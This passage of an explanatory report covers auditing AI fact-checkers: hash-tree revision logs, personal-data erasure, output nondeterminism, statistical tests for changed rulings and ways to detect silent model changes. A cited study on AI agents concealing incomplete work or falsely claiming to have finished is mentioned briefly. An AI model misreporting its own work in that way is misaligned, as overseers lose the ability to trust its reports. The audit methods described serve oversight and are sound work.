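A tamper-evident log lets outsiders detect changes to old entries, though it doesn't prevent the operator from making them. It relies on the hashes described earlier, which change if anybody alters the file. If the operator published only a hash of its entire log each day, an outsider would need the entire log to check a single entry. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, removes that need.

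Suppose the operator's log has eight entries. The operator computes a hash of each entry. It then joins the hashes in pairs and computes a hash of each pair, which leaves four. It repeats this until one hash, called the root, remains.

| Level of the tree | Hashes at that level |
|---|---|
| Root | 1–8 |
| Halves | 1–4, 5–8 |
| Pairs | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 |
| Entries | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |

The operator publishes the root with a digital signature, a code that others can verify but only the operator can produce. The root is as short as any other hash, but it depends on every entry. If the operator later changes "false" to "true" in entry 3, the hash of entry 3 changes, and so do hash 3–4, hash 1–4 and the root.

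An outsider who has a copy of entry 3 can now ask for proof that the log includes it. The operator sends her three hashes: 4, 1–2 and 5–8. She does the rest herself:

- She computes the hash of entry 3 from her own copy.
- She joins it with hash 4 and computes 3–4.
- She joins 1–2 with 3–4 and computes 1–4.
- She joins 1–4 with 5–8 and computes the root.

If her result matches the published root, the log contains exactly the entry she has, and she doesn't need to see the other seven entries to confirm this. If her copy differed from the logged entry by a single letter, the result wouldn't match, and the operator has no practical way to find three other hashes that would make it match.

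The number of hashes in such a proof grows slowly, because each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries. Eight entries need three hashes, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and a million need about 20. The 1.67 million requests that Renault and colleagues first counted over eight months would need 21. At 64 characters per hash, that is 1,344 characters, or less than a page of text.

The operator could include an entry and later replace the whole log, so an outsider also needs proof that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose she saved the root on 10 March, when the log had six entries, and it now has eight. The operator sends her one hash each for entries 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. She combines the first two hashes and checks the result against the root she saved. She then combines the hashes for 5–6 and 7–8, combines the hash for 1–4 with that result, and checks it against the new root. If both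 match, the operator has added two entries without changing the first six.

Grokipedia's relabelled edits would have failed this test. To pass, the company would have had to record each change from "approved" to "rejected" as a new entry, with the date and the error message, and leave the original approval in the log.

### Certificate Transparency

Web browsers have relied on logs of this kind for years. When somebody visits a bank's site, the browser checks a certificate, a signed file that confirms the site's encryption key belongs to the bank's web address. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files. In 2011 intruders at a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, issued a false certificate for Google, which let somebody intercept the traffic of users in Iran. Google could have objected at once if it had known about the certificate.

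Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public hash-tree logs in which certificate authorities enter the certificates they issue. Domain owners can search the logs for certificates they didn't request. In 2015 Google found one for google.com that an authority owned by Symantec had issued without permission.

The system works largely because browsers enforce it. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates without a signed promise from a log's operator to add them to the log, usually within 24 hours. An authority could still issue a certificate in secret, but Chrome users would see a warning, so the certificate would be nearly useless.

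Even an accidental error can force one of these logs to stop taking new certificates. This happened in 2021 to a log run by the company DigiCert, after a single wrong bit, probably caused by faulty hardware, left it with entries that no longer matched its published root. The mismatch proved that something had changed, but not whether the cause was fraud or a fault.

### Why outsiders must compare roots

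An operator can defeat all these proofs by keeping two logs. In one, entry 3 reads "false", as it did on 3 March. In the other, entry 3 has always read "true". The operator shows the first log's root to the post's author and the second log's root to a journalist investigating the operator's error rate. Each receives valid proofs and has no reason to suspect anything.

Readers can compare roots to check whether the operator has shown them different versions of the log. If the operator has signed two different roots for a log with eight entries, at least one version is false, and anyone can use the two signatures to prove it. This proof works only if nobody else can forge the operator's signature. Logs that have to last for decades may need newer signature methods, since the blogger thezvi reports in *AI #197* that US agencies and large technology companies are urging a rapid move to post-quantum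 cryptography.

Ordinary readers won't compare roots with strangers, so somebody has to do it for them. The operator could publish each root where everyone sees the same copy. In 1995 the company Surety began printing a hash of its records in The New York Times every week, and nobody can change the copies already in thousands of homes and libraries. Alternatively, several independent organisations, known as witnesses, could check that each new log extends the last and add their own signatures to the root. Universities or press associations could do this with few resources, because they need only the roots and a few hashes. The operator could then show people different logs only if enough witnesses helped it.

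### What such a log can't prove

Even a perfect log can contain wrong rulings. Entry 3, for example, would pass every test on 3 March, although twelve libraries had closed. The log also doesn't prove that the stated reason for a change is true, or that 6,200 people saw the old version. It only preserves what the operator wrote, so the operator can't later deny writing it.

The operator also supplies the time in each entry. A published root shows that the entries it covers existed when it was published, so an operator can't add a ruling in May and claim it was in the log in March. But the operator can wait a day to see whether a ruling causes trouble before deciding what to enter. Publishing a root every hour would leave less time for this.

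Most importantly, the log can't prove that the operator entered every ruling. Browsers don't block chatbot answers that are missing from the log. A platform could enforce a similar rule by requiring each fact-checking bot to attach a receipt to its reply, a signed promise to log the ruling within the hour. A reply without a receipt would stand out. This safeguard would be less convincing on X, where the same company runs the platform and the best-known bot.

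Outsiders can also test for missing entries by asking the system questions, saving the answers and looking for each one in the log. If the operator omits 5% of its rulings at random, 60 saved answers would include at least one omission about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954). An operator that omits only embarrassing rulings would be harder to catch, because an auditor's questions may not produce any of those rulings.

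Current systems are far from this standard. Even the status history of Community Notes is incomplete. xAI has published system prompts for Grok in a public repository that keeps earlier versions, but these cover Grok's instructions, not its individual rulings. The mathematical methods are old and free to use, but an operator would gain little from making its own mistakes easier to prove, so it will probably need pressure from a platform, a regulator or a large customer to adopt them.

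### Deleting personal data

A log that nobody can erase conflicts with the right to have personal data erased. ChatGPT once falsely claimed that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had murdered two of his children. If an automated fact-checker had ruled that claim true, a correction in the log would clear his name, but the old text in the same entry would still contain the accusation for as long as the log exists. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, he could ask the operator to erase it. The article makes exceptions for free expression, research and legal claims, among others, but an operator would struggle to justify keeping a false murder accusation public. If the operator removed the entry, nobody could recompute the tree from the remaining text.

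The usual answer is to publish only hashes and keep the text in a separate file. When Mr Holmen asks for erasure, the operator deletes the text but leaves the hash, so the proofs for other entries still work. Deleting the text isn't quite enough by itself, because a ruling is short and predictable. Somebody could hash a few thousand likely sentences about him until one matched. The European Data Protection Board warned in its 2025 draft guidance on blockchains that a hash of personal data can still count as personal data.

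The operator can prevent such guessing by adding a long random string to each entry before computing the hash. Once the operator destroys the string and the text, the hash is useless to anyone who doesn't already have both. Encrypting each entry with its own key and destroying the key has much the same effect. People who received the original entry and its random string as a receipt can still prove what the ruling was. That helps the woman who wrote the library post if the operator deletes her entry without asking, but it also means Mr Holmen can't be sure every copy is gone.

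An operator might also hide its worst rulings by deleting them and citing privacy. To limit this, it could log every deletion with the date, the legal ground and any details that don't identify the person, such as the old label, the new label and the model version. An auditor could then count how many deleted rulings had been wrong without learning whom they concerned. An outside body could also read a sample of the original entries before the operator deletes them.

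It is better to keep names out of the log from the start. The entries on the library ruling don't need the author's name, because the claim is about a city. But someone could find her account by searching for the exact wording of her post, so the log should record the claim as the system interpreted it and leave the original wording in the separate file.

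## Testing whether rulings have changed

If an operator keeps no revision log, outsiders can detect changes only from the system's answers. They can submit the same claim on two dates and compare the rulings. But a language model can give different answers to the same question within a minute, so "false" on 3 March and "true" on 10 March may not mean that anything changed.

### Why one claim can get two rulings

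| Cause | How it might apply in the library case | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| New facts | It doesn't, because 2025 was already over. A claim about how many libraries are open today could change. | A dated event between the two rulings |
| Different search results | The search finds the supplement on 10 March | The new ruling relies on other documents |
| A changed model | A newer model notices that the council report stops at September | Other rulings change too, even with the same documents |
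| Changed instructions | The operator tells the model to check which months a report covers | Rulings on similar claims change together |
| A different product or user setting | One person asks the bot on X, and another uses an app that remembers her earlier questions | The two rulings differ on the same day |
| Chance | The system answers "true" one time in ten on both dates | Repeated requests on one day give both rulings |

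Several causes can act at once. If the search finds the supplement only some of the time, the evidence has changed, but the ruling a reader gets still depends on chance.

### Where the chance comes from

Some of the randomness is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the most likely token.

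Suppose the model gives "false" a probability of 90% and "true" 10%. At a temperature of 1, the software picks answers with those probabilities. At 0.5, it squares both and rescales them to add up to 1, so "false" rises to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or 98.8%. At zero, it always picks "false". An operator could cut the "true" answers from one in ten to about one in eighty by lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5, without changing the model, instructions or evidence.

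An operator can also fix the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws, so that it makes the same draws each time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this still doesn't guarantee the same answer, because the probabilities used in those draws can shift slightly from one request to the next.

A model's token probabilities can shift between identical requests because servers process many people's requests together, in batches. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Batch size can change the order in which the server adds numbers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how this usually affects only the last digits, but can change the answer when two tokens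 are almost tied. One different token can then change the rest of the answer.

Horace He and colleagues made this argument in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes their conclusion that varying load is the main reason nearly all endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models to other programs, give inconsistent answers. According to a summary of the post on OpenAI's developer forum, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers, but all 1,000 answers were the same when the software calculated in the same way whatever the batch.

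Operators could adopt such software, but it is slower. *LLM-42* (2026) reports tests in which one component ran up to seven times slower than the ordinary version. It suggests that this may be why operators mostly reserve repeatable answers for debugging and verification.

### How often identical requests change a ruling

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček and colleagues ran the simplest version of their fact-checker twice on the same 293 claims, with the temperature set to zero and the seed fixed. With the small evidence stores, the judging model received identical requests in both runs but changed its verdict on 20 claims (6.8%). With the full stores, the request was identical for 292 claims, and 32 verdicts changed (10.9%).

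With the full stores, the system got 151 claims right in the first run and 152 in the second. But 10 correct verdicts had become wrong, 11 wrong ones had become correct, and the other 11 changed verdicts were wrong both times. The overall score doesn't show most of these changes, so an auditor has to compare rulings claim by claim.

Two consecutive runs on 714 further claims gave identical replies. Two runs on the original 293 claims, one in reverse order, also gave identical replies, but 32 of their verdicts differed from those of an earlier run. The researchers suspect that the server was reusing stored calculations from previous requests, but they didn't isolate the cause. Keeping one copy of the model loaded throughout removed most of the variation.

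Identical rulings on repeated requests are more worrying for an auditor than varying ones. Twenty requests sent in one hour may all return the same ruling because the server is in the same state, and twenty sent a week later, after a restart, may all return a different one. The auditor would see what looked like a clear reversal, although nobody had changed the model or its instructions.

Systems that plan their own searches have more opportunities to produce different results when rerun. Pavlíček and colleagues ran such a system on two machines, and 28 of the 293 verdicts differed. For 68 claims, the judging model received a different request the second time.

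These results come from a small model run on the researchers' own computers, but *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested a much stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, by repeating its judgements. The model had to decide whether another AI had admitted that its work was incomplete, concealed this, or claimed to have finished. It judged each of 774 cases eight times from identical input and gave the same answer every time in 705 of them (91.1%). Its flip rate, the share of answers that differed from the most common answer for the same case, was about 2.3%. In 43 of the other 69 cases, the split was between two closely related categories, concealing the gap and claiming to have finished. Automated fact-checkers may similarly switch more often between "false" and "partly false" than between "false" and "true".

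That test involved no search and no public claims, so 2.3% is probably a low estimate for a fact-checker on the open web. Running each claim only a few times can also make a system look more consistent than it is. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a study of scientific fact-checking, ran each input three times and counted a verdict as consistent if all three runs agreed. A claim that gets the less common of two rulings 10% of the time would still be counted as consistent 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³).

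### Building a test panel

A test panel is a fixed set of claims that an auditor puts to a system repeatedly. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built one of the largest for *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025). They combined 573 questions with 22 ways of varying the prompts and put the resulting set of more than 12,000 prompts to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024.

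Cen and colleagues separated questions whose answers should stay much the same throughout the campaign from those whose answers could reflect events. If answers to the first kind change, the system has probably changed. They found both gradual drifts and sudden shifts, usually mild but persistent. Some coincided with announced updates, while others had no known explanation. The models are now old, but the study design is still useful.

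A panel for the library case could contain these kinds of claim:

| Kind of claim | Example | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | "The central library opened in 1962." | The ruling stays the same |
| Live | "The city has 28 open libraries today." | The ruling changes when a branch opens or closes |
| Reworded | "A dozen of the city's 40 libraries shut in 2025." | The ruling matches the one on the original wording |
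| Opposed | "Only nine of the city's libraries closed in 2025." | The ruling is the opposite of the one on twelve closures |

The panel should include both true and false settled claims, or the auditor won't detect a system that has begun to reject everything. The auditor might also keep some claims private so that the operator can't prepare answers to them.

The auditor should send each request in a new conversation, with memory and personal settings switched off, and spread the requests over the day. She should save the full text of each answer, along with the time, product, settings, any displayed model name and copies of the cited pages.

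Chatbots answer in prose, so someone has to sort the answers into "true", "false" and "unclear". If a model does the sorting, an update to that model could look like a change in the fact-checker. The auditor can avoid this by keeping the original answers and re-sorting those from both dates with the same version of the model, in mixed order and with the dates removed.

Sending 200 claims 20 times each takes 4,000 requests per date. A Stanford team that tested chatbots through their ordinary websites limited itself to 150 requests every three hours. At that rate, 4,000 requests would take 80 hours. An auditor could instead send every claim a few times, then send 20 times only the claims whose rulings seem to have changed.

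### Twenty requests on each date

Suppose the auditor sent the library claim 20 times on 3 March and 20 times on 10 March:

| Date | "False" | "True" | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 18 | 2 | 10% |
| 10 March | 11 | 9 | 45% |

"False" is the more common ruling on both dates, but a reader on 10 March is much more likely to see "true".

Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. Eleven of the 40 answers were "true". If the date made no difference, those 11 could have fallen on either day, and the probability that exactly k of them fell on 3 March is

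C(11, k) × C(29, 20 − k) / C(40, 20),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The results for two or fewer are:

- Two "true" answers on 3 March: 1.38%
- One: 0.16%
- None: 0.01%

These add up to about 1.55%. A two-sided test also counts equally uneven splits in the other direction, which doubles the total to about 3.1%, so p is about 0.03.

A p-value of about 0.03 means that an unchanged system would produce a result this uneven about 3% of the time, not that there is a 3% chance the system is unchanged. By the usual 5% standard, this is weak evidence of a change. If "false" had appeared 12 times on 10 March instead of 11, p would have been about 0.065.

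She would have learned even less from a single request on each date. An unchanged system that answers "true" 10% of the time will answer "false" on the first date and "true" on the second in 9% of cases (0.9 × 0.1). Most people who notice a reversal have only one answer from each date.

The test also assumes that the 40 answers are independent, but Pavlíček and colleagues' results cast doubt on this for requests sent close together. Measurements from several ordinary days would help. If "false" made up 85% to 95% of the answers every day for two weeks, then fell to 55% and stayed there, the auditor would have much stronger evidence of a change than a single p-value.

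### False alarms across many claims

Suppose she runs the same test on 200 claims, and nothing about the system has changed. At the 5% level, she should expect about ten false alarms (200 × 0.05). Fisher's test usually gives fewer with small samples, because 20 answers can split in only a limited number of ways. But if she published the largest reversal of the 200 as if it were the only one she had tested, she would be presenting a chance result as evidence that the system had changed.

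The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each claim needs a p-value of 0.00025 or less. A claim that started at 18 "false" answers out of 20 would have to fall to 6. The correction limits the risk of any false alarm across the panel to 5%, but it misses many real changes.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It aims to keep the average share of false alarms among the flagged claims to 5%. The auditor ranks the results from the smallest p to the largest and multiplies 0.00025 by each rank to get its limit. She then finds the lowest-placed result that is within its limit, and flags it and everything above it. Here are the top five in an invented panel:

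| Rank | "False" answers out of 20, first and second date | p | Limit | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, then 9 | 0.00015 | 0.00025 | Yes |
| 2 | 18, then 6 | 0.00024 | 0.00050 | Yes |
| 3 | 20, then 10 | 0.00044 | 0.00075 | Yes |
| 4 | 18, then 7 | 0.00077 | 0.00100 | Yes |
| 5 | 18, then 11 (the library claim) | 0.031 | 0.00125 | No |

If the other 195 results are also above their limits, she flags four claims, whereas Bonferroni would flag only the first two. The library claim's result is far above its limit under either method.

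Whether a result needs correcting for multiple tests depends on why the claim was tested. The post's author wanted to know about the library claim from the start, so she can test it alone and report p = 0.03. Someone who picked it out of 200 claims because its answers had shifted can't report that figure uncorrected, but he can collect new answers for the claims that looked suspicious and test those. If ten unchanged claims had raised false alarms, retesting them at the 5% level would leave 0.5 false alarms on average.

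### Supplying the same documents on both dates

A low p-value suggests that rulings have changed but doesn't show why. To separate the effects of search and judgement, an auditor can give the system the same stored documents on both dates, with its search switched off. If the ruling changes only when the system searches for itself, the search results are the likely cause. If it also changes with the stored documents, the way the system judges evidence has changed.

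In the library case, she could run three versions of the test, with 20 requests for each version on each date:

| Evidence | "False" on 3 March | "False" on 10 March |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own search | 18 | 11 |
| The council report only | 18 | 17 |
| The council report and the supplement | 2 | 3 |

When given the same documents, the system ruled almost as it had before, so its judgement shows no detectable change. The rulings probably changed because its search had begun to find the supplement.

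The auditor can also use the table to estimate how often the system would have to find the supplement to answer "false" 55% of the time overall. On 10 March, it answered "false" 85% of the time with the report alone and 15% of the time with both documents, so it would have to find the supplement in about 43% of its searches (0.43 × 15% + 0.57 × 85% ≈ 55%). If the auditor saved the sources, she can check whether the supplement appears in about nine of the 20 answers. It may appear in fewer, since systems don't cite everything they retrieve.

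Pavlíček and colleagues used fixed documents in this way to compare ten models. They suggest that operators of regularly updated systems rerun a fixed set of claims after every update and measure the search, judgement and final checks separately, but they didn't test this.

If the judgement changed, stored documents can't show whether a new model or new instructions caused the change. Finding the cause requires testing both the model and the criteria.

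Some systems don't permit the method. Developers can often supply documents and switch off the search, but outsiders can't do this with Grok's public replies on X. With an ordinary chatbot, an auditor can paste in the documents and ask it not to search, but has to trust that it won't.

Comparing the sources cited on the two dates is easier but can mislead, because citations vary even when nothing has changed. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 health questions to GPT-5.4 three times each, both in ChatGPT and through the API. They measured overlap as the percentage of all the pages cited in two answers that appeared in both, so two answers that cite six pages each and share one overlap by 1/11, or 9%. Repeated answers overlapped by only 17% to 18% within ChatGPT or within the API, and by 10.9% between the two.

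The medical concepts that the answers added, such as diagnoses and tests, were much steadier, overlapping by about 62% between repeats. A new set of links on 10 March would therefore be weak evidence that the search had changed, unless it overlapped with the earlier set clearly less than same-day repeats overlapped with each other. The appearance of the supplement, which decides the ruling, would be stronger evidence.

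### Full Fact's before-and-after trial

Full Fact used real fact-checks to study how new evidence affects AI models' answers. In February 2026 its reporters began drafting a neutral question about each claim they were checking. They asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models the question just before publishing their article, and again afterwards. In the first five months they identified 39 major errors.

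When asked about an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all identified it as real, but all three gave correct answers after Full Fact published its article. Corrections were less consistent for AI-generated images of Earth that people had attributed to the Artemis II Moon mission. Grok and one Gemini model gave corrected answers using Full Fact's work, but two other Gemini models kept giving incorrect information.

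Full Fact asked Grok whether Keir Starmer had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK. Grok correctly said no, but added that Mamdani had accused the UK of having "lost its moral compass", which he hadn't. After Full Fact published its findings, Grok dropped the false quotation but introduced a new error by claiming that Mamdani wasn't the mayor of New York. An auditor who recorded only the answer to the main question would have missed both changes.

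The trial shows that serious errors happen, but not how often. Full Fact's article reports 39 errors without giving the total number of answers, and its reporters chose claims they were already checking. A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out chance unless testers repeat the requests both before and after. Where a chatbot cited Full Fact's article, the article probably caused the correction. For the other corrections, it would help to compare the results with those for false claims for which no fact-check appeared between the two requests.

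### The dispute over the developer channel

OpenAI and Google objected to Full Fact's use of their APIs. OpenAI said this wasn't the typical consumer experience of ChatGPT. It also said that some results might depend on Full Fact having used links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. Google said that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel that doesn't represent how most people use AI. It said that Gemini "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google tested them on the Gemini website. X didn't respond.

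Full Fact replied that outsiders can't tell which version people are using in apps or online, so it had sampled three Gemini models. For ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4, it used the API without specifying a particular model.

The Stanford team's study, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), supports the companies' general point. The team sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the ordinary website, using new accounts and fresh browser sessions. Each question went through both channels within seconds, five times in all. The team corrected for 63 comparisons with the Benjamini–Hochberg method.

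All seven systems were less accurate on their websites than through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. The websites were also less consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time on the websites and 96.9% of the time through the API. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, the figures were 90.9% and 96.5%. The gap varied by subject, and in some tests the website did better.

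This makes it harder to assume that Full Fact would have found fewer errors in the consumer products. Renault and colleagues' earlier comparison gives similar evidence for Grok, whose API versions agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. But Wang and colleagues used standard test questions, not breaking news or images, and switched off web search or told the model not to use it. They also couldn't confirm that each website ran exactly the same model as the API. Their results therefore don't show how ChatGPT would have judged the Ryanair picture.

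Researchers can't simply adjust the API to match the website. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of the companies' system prompts, the API's answers became about as inconsistent as the website's, but the average absolute difference in accuracy between the two only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points.

Google's other points are only partly convincing. Two of the three Gemini models were from an older generation, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Full Fact described as part of the newest generation, also made errors. Google ran its own test after Full Fact contacted it, when many of the fact-checks were presumably already online. A correct answer in that test doesn't show what a user would have read before the fact-checks were published.

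The API results also matter because other companies build products on these models. For example, the AI note writer that Li and Bakker tested on Community Notes used models from xAI and OpenAI.

A joint test could settle most of the dispute. Before Full Fact published an article, its reporters would put the question to the API and the consumer product at the same time, several times with a link to the post and several times with the image file. They would repeat this after publication and save every answer. The results would show how much of the error rate came from the channel, how much from the links, and how much from chance.

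Full Fact could do much of this without the companies' help, using a tool that Wang and colleagues have released for questioning chatbots through the chatbots' websites. But Wang and colleagues warn that terms of service may forbid automated use, even for research. Pu and colleagues want regulators to make companies that offer health chatbots give researchers large-scale access to the version consumers use, and the same argument applies to fact-checking.

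Only the companies can address Full Fact's point about versions. They could show a version number with each reply and let outsiders query that version later. The number would need to cover the instructions and search settings as well as the model. Even then, personal settings such as memory could make two users' answers differ.

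## Testing whether the underlying model has changed

An auditor can test whether a model has changed even if she can't find out which version is answering her. She sends the same requests to an endpoint on two dates and uses a two-sample test to check whether both sets of answers could have come from an unchanged model. Individual answers vary by chance, but if nothing has changed, the probability of each possible answer to a request stays the same. Some of the best tests send a single letter rather than a claim.

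### Two versions of ChatGPT

An early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared accuracy instead. It tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 by asking whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2% on the same questions.

The study didn't uncover a silent change, because OpenAI offered the versions under separate dates. It is more useful as a warning about accuracy scores. Half of the numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 called about 99% of all the numbers composite, so it was bound to score about 50%. It had also stopped working through the problem step by step, even though the prompt asked it to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. This was a real problem for anyone who used that prompt, but the score was little guide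 to how much else about the model had changed.

### Comparing whole answers

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared the wording of answers and ignored whether they were correct. They studied Llama, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download. Many companies sell access to Llama and can save money by quantising it (storing the model's numbers with fewer digits). Customers then get slightly different answers and may never find out why.

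The test sends each of about 25 prompts roughly ten times to the endpoint and ten times to a reference, such as Meta's published model running on the auditor's own computer. A typical prompt asks the model to continue a paragraph from Wikipedia. Software then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character or token. If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources should resemble each other as closely as answers from one source do. The test measures this with

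(average similarity within set 1) + (average similarity within set 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, and two answers from different sources match at 9. The result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the model had not changed, the result would be close to 0.

In simulations with quantised models and models that left a hidden watermark in their text, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a real difference about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the models Meta had released. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Only two of the nine companies disclosed techniques that could alter the answers. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The team says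 it didn't share the results with any provider before publication.

Nobody outside xAI has a reference copy of a closed model such as the current Grok, so an auditor has to compare the endpoint's new answers with answers somebody saved earlier.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Collecting long answers every hour is expensive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that the token probabilities behind an answer are a much cheaper signal. Some endpoints return the highest of these probabilities with the answer, as logarithms, so a probability of 0.5 appears as about −0.69 and one of 0.9 as about −0.11. They show how close the alternatives were to the token the software picked, which can't be seen from the answer alone.

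The method has five steps:

- Send the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply.
- Record the log probabilities, which endpoints typically return for the top 5 to 20 tokens.
- Repeat the request, because the values fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed.
- Average the values for each token, separately for each date.
- Find the difference between the two averages for each token, ignore its sign, and average these differences over all the tokens.

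If a token is missing from one reply's list, the method gives it the lowest value on that list. As a formula, the result is

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n,

where a₁ is the first token's average log probability on the first date, b₁ is its average on the second date, and n is the number of tokens. Here is an invented example with two tokens and four requests on each date:

| Token | Values on 3 March | Average | Values on 10 March | Average | Difference |
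|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "y" | −0.48, −0.50, −0.50, −0.52 | −0.50 | −0.58, −0.60, −0.60, −0.62 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| "The" | −1.47, −1.50, −1.50, −1.53 | −1.50 | −1.27, −1.30, −1.30, −1.33 | −1.30 | 0.20 |

S is (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15. To find out whether chance could explain this, the software splits the eight replies into two groups of four in each of the 70 possible ways and recalculates S each time. Only the real grouping and the same grouping with the dates swapped give a value as high as 0.15, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. Ten replies from each date could be split in 184,756 ways, so in practice the software tries a random selection of the possible splits.

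### How well it works

The researchers tested the method on five small open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They made 58 altered versions of each, with changes ranging from drastic to as mild as a single step of fine-tuning (extra training on new examples).

Each method was evaluated by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the method scores a comparison of the original model with an altered one higher than a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

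| Method | Requests in each round | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | The letter "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts with answers of 50 tokens | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume one round an hour at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. Price is the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking. The algebra questions cost over 2,000 times as much, yet the 95% intervals for the two methods' AUCs overlap considerably (0.864 to 0.958 for log-probability tracking and 0.802 to 0.944 for the algebra questions). The low score for model equality testing doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' results, because many of the alterations here were very slight.

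Most endpoints don't return probabilities, which limits the method. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to more than 60 providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned them. Every xAI model available there did, so outsiders could at least track the models that xAI sells to developers.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues also sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers, over more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of monitoring. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and users might expect to be stable, accounted for 34 of the 37. xAI's 14 endpoints showed one change, in Grok 4, and OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none.

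These figures probably undercount the changes. The researchers flagged a change only if S between one day's replies and the next exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. An S of 1.0 means a typical token's probability rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The example above, with an S of 0.15, would not have qualified, and neither would many of the subtle alterations in the benchmark.

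No provider confirmed any of the changes. In June and July 2025, the researchers asked several providers about changes they had suspected by then. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 changes looks trivial, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed.

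### Prompts on the border between two answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only the model's answers. It uses border inputs, which are prompts that leave two tokens almost exactly tied as the model's first choice.

For most prompts, one first token is clearly the most probable, so an endpoint at temperature zero always returns it, even after a small change to the model. When two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can decide between them, and the endpoint sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the model usually makes one of them clearly more probable, and the endpoint then returns only that token. An auditor can detect this by repeating the prompt, without knowing any probabilities.

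Low temperatures help because they magnify small differences between tokens' scores. The model gives each token a score, from which the software calculates its probability. If only two tokens are serious candidates and their scores differ by d, the software picks the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)), where T is the temperature. Suppose a small change to the model moves d from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which nobody would notice, but at 0.001 it rises to 99.995%.

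Auditors find border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They then send five of these prompts 50 times each to learn the usual mix of answers, and later send each one three times to check whether the mix has changed. If a prompt normally produces two answers equally often, all three replies will match by chance 25% of the time (2 × 0.5³). This will happen with all five prompts only about 0.1% of the time, assuming the replies are independent.

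On an extended version of the earlier benchmark, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year. Model equality testing, also at temperature zero, cost $67 and reached 0.88. The researchers looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one on 73% to 78% of them, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they counted models that had to reason first. The test doesn't work on some reasoning models because their first tokens are hidden.

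In a separate run, the team checked 53 endpoints every day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One change occurred because Together AI began redirecting requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different one on 29 January 2026, according to its public changelog. So the test can detect a real replacement, although in this case the company had announced it. The causes of the other seven changes are uncertain.

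### Comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy

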